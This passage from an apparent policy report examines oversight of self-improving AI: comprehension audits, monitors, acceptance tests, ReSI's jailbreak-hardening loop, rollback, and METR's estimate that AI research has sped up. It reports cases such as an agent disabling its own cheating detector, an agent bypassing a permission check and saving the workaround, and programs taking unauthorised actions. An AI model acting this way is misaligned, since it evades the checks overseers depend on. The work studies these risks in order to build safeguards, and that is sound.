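All these signatures are worth little if the signers cannot follow the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". They think the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. They found more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

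The human reviewer's workload does not obviously shrink as the system matures, either. In Zhang's loop, agents could only propose changes to the system, and a human reviewed them and applied the accepted ones. Proposals rose from 0.40 per finished task in the first project to 1.50 in the last. The last figure comes from nine proposals and six tasks, so the rise may be partly noise, but there is no sign of a fall.

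Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing whether people understand the research they are responsible for. Independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as a new dataset or a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible, much as examiners do in a thesis defence. Those people may not use AI during the audit. Together they must show a thorough understanding of the design, the process and how the implementation behaves, and good familiarity with the findings. If they fail, they must pause that work, and any release that depends on it, until they have filled the gap in their understanding. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must roll back affected releases. The overhead should stay modest because auditors check only a sample of the research.

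This would fit B well. Before the second generation, an auditor could ask the research lead to explain the data recipe without notes from the model. But the audits do not require anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody can reliably do so. A start-up could pass by showing that its people understand the process and still not know what the successor model had learned, so it would have to rely on tests for that.

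Approval can also become a formality, with a tired person clicking "yes". Financial regulators have already faced this concern. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested in May that retaining overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop. B's panel could keep both by requiring one named person to answer for each successor and recording how often approvers refuse a proposal or ask for changes. A low refusal rate proves nothing by itself, since the proposals may be good. The panel would learn more by occasionally submitting a proposal with a known fault and checking whether the approver notices.

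Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that their design for the second monitor assumes the company would be willing, or legally required, to let another provider's model inspect its work. A frontier developer would be showing its research to a rival, and given Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, it seems unlikely to agree to that unless the law requires it. The panel could partly address this by running the monitor on the developer's premises, so that the rival supplies a model and receives nothing back. Arranging a second monitor is easier for B's start-up, because it can probably buy access to a commercial model like any other customer. But it would still be sending its methods to a much larger competitor, so it might also want the monitor run on its own premises.

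### Keeping people inside the loop

Another approach is to have people take part in the improvement loop rather than supervise it from outside. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, call for "co-improvement", in which AI systems learn to do AI research together with human researchers. People and AI would jointly choose problems, build benchmarks, invent methods, design and run experiments, and analyse what went wrong. Weston and Foerster want developers to treat collaboration as a skill with its own benchmarks and training data, much as they have done with coding. They also want the collaboration to make the humans better researchers.

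Weston and Foerster claim that having humans and AI improve AI together is both safer and faster than autonomous self-improvement. They argue that it is safer because people involved at every step have more chances to steer and can notice when the stated goal leaves out something humans need. They argue that it is faster because today's AI is too immature to improve itself fully, and because humans and AI are good at different things. Human researchers took many wrong turns before past advances, such as the pairing of the ImageNet dataset with the AlexNet network, and a good AI collaborator should shorten the search for the next one. Weston and Foerster offer no experiment that compares the two approaches.

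A rough calculation gives the price if they are wrong about speed. Let *h* be the share of a project's original duration that needs human work which AI cannot hurry, and let AI do the rest *a* times faster. The project as a whole then speeds up by

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*a*)

If human work originally takes a fifth of a project's time and AI does the rest ten times faster, the whole project runs about 3.6 times faster, compared with ten times faster for a fully autonomous system of equal quality. Even with infinitely fast AI, the human work would limit the speedup to five times. Anthropic has similarly predicted that human review will become the bottleneck once people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

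Co-improvement is faster only while human participation improves the research more than it slows it down. It was easier to believe that this condition held in December 2025. Bodkin and colleagues note that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development, meaning that it did most of a task, from a high-level request to completion, while a person supervised. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. Much of the work was therefore still joint, which gives Weston and Foerster some support, but the trend toward AI-led research weakens their case.

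Working alongside an AI does not automatically keep people capable, either. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at debugging, and they were not significantly faster on average. Co-improvement would have to be designed to counter that effect.

The safety argument for co-improvement is stronger. The delay is useful if people spend the extra time understanding and redirecting the work. This protection is temporary, though, because Weston and Foerster expect a successful programme to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. At B, researchers would decide with the model what each successor should learn, then study that successor's failures before going on. The start-up would have to hire the researchers it had hoped to do without,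 and its investors might reasonably ask why a competitor does not have to do the same.

### A version for small groups

A professor and three students cannot staff two monitors, an audit team and a panel on call. Nor do they need to for experiment A, in which an agent with fixed weights rewrites its own scaffold. Zhang's loop suggests how much one person can manage. Agents there could write proposals but not edit the rules or the program that ran them, and their reports of success counted for nothing unless the tests passed. In symbols,

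*S*ⱼ = *S*ⱼ₋₁ ⊕ *A*ⱼ

where *S* is the system's scripts and prompts after project *j* and *A* is the set of proposals that the human accepted and applied. Nothing else may change *S*.

For A, the risk probably doesn't justify requiring approval for each edit, as long as the agent cannot change the benchmark, the sandbox or the log. These restrictions need not prevent progress. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, a small model raised its accuracy on held-out problems from 20% to 70% even though it could not edit the criteria for accepting changes.

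After another firm's agents probed its website, the research group Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before testing, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes the episode. Those standards are a good base for a lighter procedure, which for A might consist of the following:

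1. The group writes a one-page plan that names the model, what the agent may change and when the run will stop. It gets consent from anyone whose systems the agent will use.
2. The agent works in a sandbox with restricted network access and a spending limit. The benchmark sits where the agent cannot edit it.
3. The sandbox, not the agent, writes the log, and a copy goes to a machine that the group does not control, such as one run by the university.
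4. Two named people can stop the run at any time, and one of them is not on the project. The firm whose agents probed Epoch's website had a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave.
5. The group publishes what happened, including any failures.

This drops the second provider and the external panel, so the group decides when to restart after a stop. That is acceptable while the worst likely outcome is two wasted weeks. Once the agent is allowed to train weights, as in B, the group should not decide this alone. Few universities would have enough such cases to justify their own panel, but several could share one.

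## Checking that each new version is still safe

Experiment B, in which a start-up's open-weight model trains a chain of successors, depends on the acceptance test more than on any other safeguard.

The tester gives the old and new versions the same tasks in the same environment, has the same judge score both, and takes the difference. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* writes this as

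Δ*r* = *r*(*S*ₜ₊₁; *J*\*, *E*\*) − *r*(*S*ₜ; *J*\*, *E*\*)

Here *r* is the measured rate of one kind of harm, *S* is the system, and *J*\* and *E*\* are a judge and an environment that stay fixed. A positive result means the new version is riskier. The tests should also differ from the tasks the system improved on. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a good design, in which agents gain experience on harmless household tasks and are then tested on a separate set of harmful instructions.

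A new version needs more than a better average score to pass. If it solves ten new tasks but fails four that the old version solved, it has a net gain of six, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that such a gain can hide the losses. These losses are common. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent proposed 2,306 rules for its own behaviour over 16 runs, and the checks rejected 46% of them. Most of the rejected rules fixed the problem they targeted but broke behaviour that the tests protected. The accepted rules may also have broken behaviour that no test covered.

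### How small risks add up

As an illustration, suppose each version has an independent 2% chance of carrying a safety fault that the acceptance test misses. The chance of at least one such fault in *n* versions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A better test or a shorter chain helps a great deal:

| Chance of a missed fault per version | After 10 versions | After 50 versions |
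|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

The 2% risk could arise if one version in ten introduces a fault and the test misses one in five of those faults. If the test missed only one in 50, the risk would fall to 0.2%. To keep the total risk across all 50 versions below 5%, the start-up would need to reduce the risk per version to about 0.1%.

Real versions are not independent, which can make the risk better or worse. If the test can't detect a particular fault, it may miss that fault every time. In the extreme case, 2% of runs would have the fault in all 50 versions and the other 98% would have none. The chance of at least one fault would be only 2%, but an affected run would have no safe version to go back to. The risk per version may also rise if the system gets more capable while the test stays the same. If it rose steadily from 2% to 6% over the 50 versions,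 the chance of at least one fault would be about 87%.

Retesting for old faults helps. If each round had a 2% chance of introducing a fault into a fault-free version, and each later round had a 20% chance of finding and removing an inherited fault, the chance that the current version carries one would level off at about 9% (0.02 / 0.22), however long the run lasted.

### Evolutionary safety

In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Peking University survey how faults persist and spread in this way. Their main example is a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check. This is an ordinary failure if the agent keeps no record of the workaround, but it becomes an evolutionary risk if the agent saves the workaround as a reusable skill and a later model trains on the resulting work.

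The survey distinguishes six recurring forms of risk, which can overlap:

1. *Intent drift.* The system's priorities move away from the intended ones, as when a research agent comes to prefer publishable findings to replication.
2. *Error accumulation and amplification.* Later updates build on earlier mistakes, and apparent success reinforces them.
3. *Experience contamination.* False, biased or planted information gets into memories or other material that the system reuses.
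4. *Safety-property erosion.* A safeguard that used to work weakens while performance improves. A fine-tuned model may become more capable but refuse harmful requests less reliably.
5. *Evaluator drift and selection distortion.* The judge's standards change, or a judge with a fixed bias keeps choosing unsafe candidates.
6. *Risk inheritance and propagation.* Unsafe tendencies reach successors or other systems, sometimes through training data that looks harmless.

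Its taxonomy then groups the places where such changes persist into five domains: the agent's saved state (memories, skills and tools), the model's weights, the evaluators and other feedback, the hardware and execution environment, and the update procedure itself. The last domain also covers systems that adapt to one another. A fault in the update procedure is especially serious because it can affect every later version.

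An ordinary acceptance test covers a single version or update. The survey proposes also tracking the whole run to record how long unsafe behaviour lasts, whether it returns after a repair, and which descendant versions inherit it. It also proposes a useful experiment in which testers introduce a controlled fault, let the system update itself, remove the source of the fault, and test whether the behaviour remains. B's start-up could do this cheaply by planting a harmless quirk in one batch of training data.

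The survey reports no experiments of its own and doesn't estimate how common each form is. Its only worked numerical example illustrates selection distortion. Two equally likely candidates take harmful actions 10% and 30% of the time, an average of 20%. A selection rule that always picks the second one raises the risk by 10 percentage points. To measure this distortion in practice, developers would have to keep and test the candidates they reject, which few would otherwise have a reason to do.

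### ReSI, a loop with a fixed acceptance rule

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, turned the self-improvement loop towards safety itself. The researchers, most of them affiliated with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, built a system that repeatedly attacks a model and retrains it to resist the attacks. Each round works as follows:

1. Three automated methods attack the current model with harmful requests, and the system saves the attacks that succeed.
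2. The system runs short training trials that pair each source of attacks with each available training method. Up to two promising recipes go forward.
3. It trains those recipes in full, with up to three revisions per training phase if a result falls short. GPT-4o helps to propose and revise recipes.
4. The best model that passes the acceptance rule becomes the target of the next round. The loop stops when no candidate passes, or after three rounds.

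A candidate *M*′ may replace the current model *M*ₜ only if

ASR(*M*ₜ) − ASR(*M*′) > 0

BC(*M*′) ≥ BC(*M*₀) − *ε*

IF(*M*′) ≥ IF(*M*₀) − *ε*

ASR is the attack success rate, BC (benign compliance) is the share of harmless requests the model fully answers, and IF is the model's score for following instructions. *M*₀ is the original model, and the tolerance *ε* is three percentage points. The second condition matters because a model that refused everything would resist every attack.

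Comparing with *M*₀ is a good choice because if the rule compared each candidate with its parent, a model could lose three points in every round, or nine over three rounds, and pass each time. Statisticians who studied updates to medical software called this kind of slow decline "bio-creep". China's medical regulator also uses a fixed reference point. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a device's algorithm must stay locked in use, and the maker must resubmit it for review if new training data significantly changes its performance compared with the last registered version.

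Zheng and colleagues tested four models. WildJailbreak supplied the harmful requests for training and a separate set for testing. The training did not use X-Teaming, in which several AI agents adapt an attack over a conversation.

| Model | Rounds accepted | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | X-Teaming attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.1% → 0.5% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
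| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.2% → 2.6% | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.2% → 0.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.1% → 0.4% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

The X-Teaming results are the most impressive, because the models had not trained on that attack. Its average success rate fell from 86.0% to 31.5%, compared with 56.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of the four frontier models in the comparison. On Qwen, however, an existing training method called MAGIC did equally well against X-Teaming without the search over recipes. X-Teaming also still worked 17% to 43% of the time, which is a serious weakness in a model that has passed its acceptance test.

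The rule did stop some bad updates. One Qwen candidate scored 92% for following instructions, six points below the original, so the system rejected it. The system then trained that candidate further, and a later checkpoint scored 96% and passed.

### What ReSI's rule cannot catch

A rule can catch declines only in what it measures. Ministral's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 71.2% to 66.2%, and the rule allowed this drop because it included no test of reasoning. It also included no test for sabotage, deception or misuse of permissions, which matter more than refusals in a system that trains its own successor. The judge counted an attack as successful only if the response received the worst of five grades, so an answer with explicitly prohibited content could still count as safe if it did not fully meet the request.

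The test sets are also small. The rule measured benign compliance on 50 requests, so each request was worth two percentage points. If the original model answered 48 of them, a candidate would need to answer 47 to pass, and one whose true rate had dropped to 90% would still pass about a quarter of the time. Small samples are also weak evidence that successful attacks are rare. If none of 128 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence, since 0.977¹²⁸ ≈ 0.05).

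The rule has another gap for models that are already fairly safe. If fewer than 5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeed, the system switches to 50 requests from a harder attack, H-CoT, and lets the WildJailbreak success rate rise by up to two percentage points. It measures that rise from the current model, not the original, so safety could decline slowly over successive versions, which the rest of the rule prevents.

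Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the requests used to select models also appear in the final tests for H-CoT, benign compliance and instruction following. Those results are therefore not independent evidence, and they also come from single runs. The X-Teaming results do not have this overlap.

### Why repeated selection overstates progress

When a system uses a test to choose among many candidates, the top score tends to be inflated, even if the test is fair. A candidate's score is its true ability plus some luck, and the highest scorer has usually had good luck. Suppose four candidates all have a true accuracy of 70%, with independent errors. On a 16-question test, each score has a standard error of about 11.5 points, and the best of the four will on average score about 12 points too high. On 256 questions, the excess is about 3 points.

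In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much test scores overstate improvement when models rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scores better. They checked the results on 600 questions that were not used to select rewrites. In the main experiment, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the loop reused 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it reused 256. In a smaller experiment that began with an already competent instruction, loops with 16 questions reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but performance actually fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other.

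A held-out test, which the system never uses for selection, largely solves this problem. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias and used about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points, so developers can use a small held-out test to detect a large false gain, but not to confirm a small real one. They also have to replace the questions once they start choosing versions by the results, because the test is then no longer held out.

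This experiment measured accuracy, but the same statistics should apply to safety scores. A developer who trains twenty candidates and keeps the one with the fewest harmful responses will probably overestimate how safe that candidate is.

Stricter acceptance rules are a less certain remedy. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose an error budget for the whole run. If *δ* is the acceptable chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement, the *k*th test gets the allowance

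*α*ₖ = *δ* / [*k*(*k* + 1)]

With a budget of 5%, the first test may be wrong 2.5% of the time, the second 0.83% and the tenth only 0.045%. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. The guarantee holds even if the tests are not independent, but each test must be valid given what came before, and the system must be unable to alter the tests or the budget.

In one simulation, a quick screening test let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. With the error budget, which gives each successive test a smaller error allowance, this happened in none of 2,000 runs, but it took 8.9 times as many evaluations. Giving every test the same 5% allowance also produced no errors and needed fewer evaluations than the error budget. The shrinking allowance also makes real improvements harder to adopt. In another setting, the chance of accepting a modest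 improvement was down to 5% by the tenth test, compared with 29% under a fixed allowance.

*PACE* (2026) limits the chance of error in each decision rather than across the whole run, because a run-wide correction sometimes missed the genuine improvement entirely. Hu and Tang found that none of the stricter rules they tested beat keeping whichever version scored better. For performance, *PACE*'s approach is probably better, because a useless change does little harm. For safety faults that could do lasting damage, it makes more sense to limit the chance of even one across the whole run. Wu and colleagues' guarantee covers only average improvement, though, so a change could pass their test and still make a rare disaster more likely.

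### Retesting and rolling back

An unchanged version can become unsafe when the conditions it runs in change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had language models make small programs more efficient. The original programs checked for permission before each protected action. Some optimised programs saved the answer and checked again only when the user's access token changed, and they passed every test. The researchers then added a new kind of permission that someone else could withdraw without changing the token. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now took unauthorised actions, while the slower originals still worked correctly.

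The system did not always recover after new tests exposed the fault. In a follow-up that used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, selecting programs by their old scores kept an unsafe one in 22 of 48 runs, even though the archive contained a correct one every time. After the researchers refreshed the scores, every selected program passed the original tests, but 3 of 48 still took unauthorised actions on new combinations of events. Retesting only the program used as the starting point for the next edit left the unsafe programs running, whereas retesting the program about to run removed them, as judged by the original tests.

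Rejecting a bad successor does not help if the version that stays in use is also faulty. In 14 cases where the current program and both proposed replacements failed, keeping the current program never restored safety, while going back to the original always did. The original was also a better starting point for repairs. Of the same 42 faulty programs, 14 were still unsafe after the models edited the current code for six rounds, compared with one when they edited the original.

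Rollback works only if the earlier version still passes today's tests. The last approved version was not always safe, because some of these versions had passed the old tests but failed the new ones. If no version passes, the system should pause. These precautions still allowed useful progress. Full testing and tested rollback both ended with correct programs that used on average more than 43% fewer resources to run, not counting those used for testing. However, the tasks were small and had clear rules about what was allowed. B's start-up would find it much harder to write a complete test for a language model's behaviour.

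### What guidelines should require

Keeping the tests outside a system's control stops it from passing by making them easier, but this safeguard has less experimental support than held-out questions or rollback. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* proposes that developers set the acceptance criteria before they build a new capability, and that the release gate learn only in ways that do not loosen it. A Darwin Gödel Machine agent disabled its own cheating detector, which shows that the danger is real, but one case cannot show how much outside control reduces it.

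| Guideline | Support |
|---|---|
| Retest a version before it runs, and again when its tools, permissions or surroundings change | Experiment: Zhang and colleagues' permission tasks |
| Decide in advance what happens if every candidate fails: a retested earlier version or a pause | Experiment: the same tasks |
| Report results on held-out questions, with the margin of error | Experiment: Hu and Tang, on accuracy only |
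| Set a limit on errors for the whole run | Proof and simulation: Wu and colleagues, on improvement and not safety |
| Compare each successor with the original version as well as its parent | Argument; Zheng and colleagues use the original for two measures but did not test the alternative |
| Keep the tests and the acceptance rule outside the system's control | Mostly argument, plus observed tampering |
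| Trace and retest everything derived from a faulty version | Argument only |

For B, someone outside the start-up should keep the held-out questions and report only a pass or a fail, since detailed scores would help the start-up, or its model, tune the next version to the test. The start-up should also keep the original model ready to run, although going back to it would lose all later progress.

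Not every change needs all of these checks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends stricter release checks for agents with powerful tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read, because testing delays useful updates. In B, where sorting changes this way saves little, the start-up could instead train fewer generations and test each one more thoroughly. At the illustration's 2% risk per version, stopping after 10 versions instead of 50 cuts the chance of a missed fault from 64% to 18%, even if the test doesn't improve.

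## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold depends on whether AI progress has doubled in speed, and outsiders can apply such a rule only if they can measure that speed themselves. Regulators, academics and rival companies all need these measurements to judge whether a threshold is near, but none can produce them alone, which makes them a form of shared infrastructure. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the evidence now comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

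Even a simple published figure can be reported inconsistently. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the eightfold increase as code per day compared with 2024. It also gave Claude's share of the code as more than 80% in its text but more than 90% in its headline.

Discussions of the subject often run together four quantities:

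- the share of code or research tasks that AI does
- how much more useful work researchers get done because of AI
- how fast the capabilities of new models rise
- whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner

A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on the next. AI could write all the code for experiments nobody needed, or researchers could work much faster but then have to wait for processors. The pace of progress could also double once and never increase again.

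### From code to useful work

Claude led 26% of research tasks by August. This figure is more informative than Claude's share of the code because it counts whole pieces of work, but neither figure measures how much more the company achieves.

The eightfold rise in code is hard to explain by faster coding alone. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every experiment needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could only double their output of code, because the other work would fill the whole day. So either AI has sped up the other work too, or much of the new code is code that people would not have bothered to write before.

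A July note from METR (2026) lists reasons to discount the code. AI may use more than twice as many lines for the same function. It may also speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that is only 5–20% as valuable as normal code, and some researchers may simply enjoy generating code. If seven of every eight lines were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, an eightfold rise in lines would be only a 1.7-fold rise in value. Kwa, who wrote the note, still thinks AI has plausibly more than doubled researchers' productivity, though others at METR disagree.

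Asking people how much faster they work with AI is easy but unreliable. In a survey about work in March 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value produced, and warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) also gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

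Controlled trials, by contrast, can underestimate how much AI helps. When METR (2026) tried to compare developers' work with and without AI, the people most optimistic about AI tended to stay out of the study, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore probably underestimated the benefit, and the underestimate will grow as people come to depend on the tools.

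### METR's estimate of the pace

The best evidence on pace comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models.

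The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for combining results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR concluded from all its evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks. Readers cannot fully check the estimate because of Anthropic's redactions.

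The estimated speedup depends heavily on where one places the break in the trend. Anthropic tried several breaks in an analysis from the spring. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, its scores went from rising 15.5 points a year to rising 28.8, or 1.9 times as fast. With the break at the next Opus model, they rose more than four times as fast as before. The second estimate used only a couple of months of releases after the break, so a single unusually good model could account for most of the increase.

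### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the rise and everything else contributed 0.2. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplied it by

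2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

This assumes that the contributions add up, so that removing AI would leave the other 0.2 unchanged. If they multiply instead, the doubling splits into a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 for AI and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 for the rest. The choice matters much less than the uncertainty about the pace. With the same 80% share and additive contributions, AI's factor would be about 1.2 if the pace had risen to 1.3, and about 2.1 if it had risen to 3.

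The 80% is open to challenge too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from the fact that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI helps them produce more ideas, the company has a good reason to give them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute for training the final model. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

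*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is compute for research. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain, counted in doublings. On that reckoning 80% shrinks to 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Whether to count the extra compute as part of AI's effect depends on the purpose of the measurement. A forecast should probably include it, since the company would have had less use for the compute without AI. A regulator would want to measure it separately, because a limit on research compute could remove that part of the speed-up without restricting the AI tools.

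### How much faster the researchers must be

A doubled pace implies a much larger rise in researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) works out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better software. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and compute still does, software must now contribute three for the total to go from two to four. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
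2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments has not sped up, labour must rise by the square of the software speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra suggests about 10 times, with wide uncertainty.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, but METR has warned about self-reports of this kind, so the match is weak confirmation. In July, Kwa expected AI to double overall research output once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Much of the gap between Kwa's 3.5 and Cotra's 10 probably comes from different definitions. Kwa seems to be doubling the output of research, whereas Cotra doubles the growth of capabilities, to which research is only one input. A threshold defined only as "twice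 as fast" could refer to either.

### Why other figures differ

Anthropic's own estimates of the speedup rose over the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the documentation for a Haiku model. The figure was 1.9 once METR added more recent internal models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic thought the estimate of just below 2 in its private August report was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

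Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI has announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. This goal is a useful guide to the company's intentions, but a target date cannot be compared with a measured rate of progress.

Independent tests gave less alarming results. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. In November, METR found a speed-up of 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on METR's tests of public models and warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

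These results can all be right because they measure different things. Epoch AI tests models that the public can use, while Anthropic's data include unreleased ones. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see an unchanged trend apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. The tests also differ, since Anthropic's index draws on internal benchmarks. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have been partly catching up, in which case its pace would rise more than the field's.

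Combined figures can also mislead, because their growth can speed up even when no component's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looks at the combined revenue of frontier companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it.

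The timing of releases can also mislead, because a company that releases models more often may seem to progress faster. Epoch AI therefore prepares its data in four ways, one of which is to draw a straight line between successive record-holders. Developers could easily adopt that practice.

### Whether progress feeds on itself

A doubled pace could be a single step up or the start of a runaway process. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has modelled the difference for a world in which AI does all the research and the stock of hardware stays fixed. The model relates the efficiency of AI software, *S*, to all the research effort so far, *R*:

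*S* ∝ *R*^*r*

The returns parameter *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. More efficient software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, so effort per year grows in step with *S*. It follows that each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. At *r* = 1 every doubling takes equally long, and progress is steady. Above 1 the doublings come faster and faster, and below 1 they slow down.

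| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 53 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 6 months |

Forethought's central estimate was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both a process that soon fades and one that accelerates. Even a high value would eventually have to fall, since software cannot become more efficient forever.

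In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who worked on Forethought's model, considers what METR's findings add about each link in the loop. Better models have supplied much more research labour than he expected. That labour has sped up progress without running into a shortage of compute for experiments, which is evidence against the view of economists who expected such a shortage to block any large gain. A shortage could still limit progress later. He also thinks research effort yields slightly more progress than he had believed. Overall, he considers runaway progress only moderately more likely than before and thinks it "could go either way". Even without runaway progress, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

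Davidson's argument about compute assumes that only labour has sped up. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also scaled up compute for experiments, then nobody has yet seen what happens when labour grows much faster than compute, and the evidence against a compute bottleneck is weaker. Data on Anthropic's research compute would do much to settle this.

### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can accept almost all of these figures and still deny that they show self-improvement. Compilers, which turn readable code into machine instructions, have written nearly all machine code for decades, but people don't regard that as an intelligence explosion. Toner and colleagues describe some observers who see AI tools similarly, as the next step after modern programming languages and spreadsheets. Benchmark scores rise for many reasons, and gains on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messier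 work. IFP adds that a lack of data could limit progress, and that even full automation might only sustain the present trend.

METR's findings support part of this. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". AI also does not seem to have been the main cause of the acceleration when it began.

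The case that AI is speeding up AI research no longer depends on lines of code. METR looked at compute and staffing as well as scores, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI is also doing research work beyond writing code. IFP reports that Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. People chose the problem and how to score it, so the result is better evidence of AI's ability to run experiments than of its ability to decide which experiments matter.

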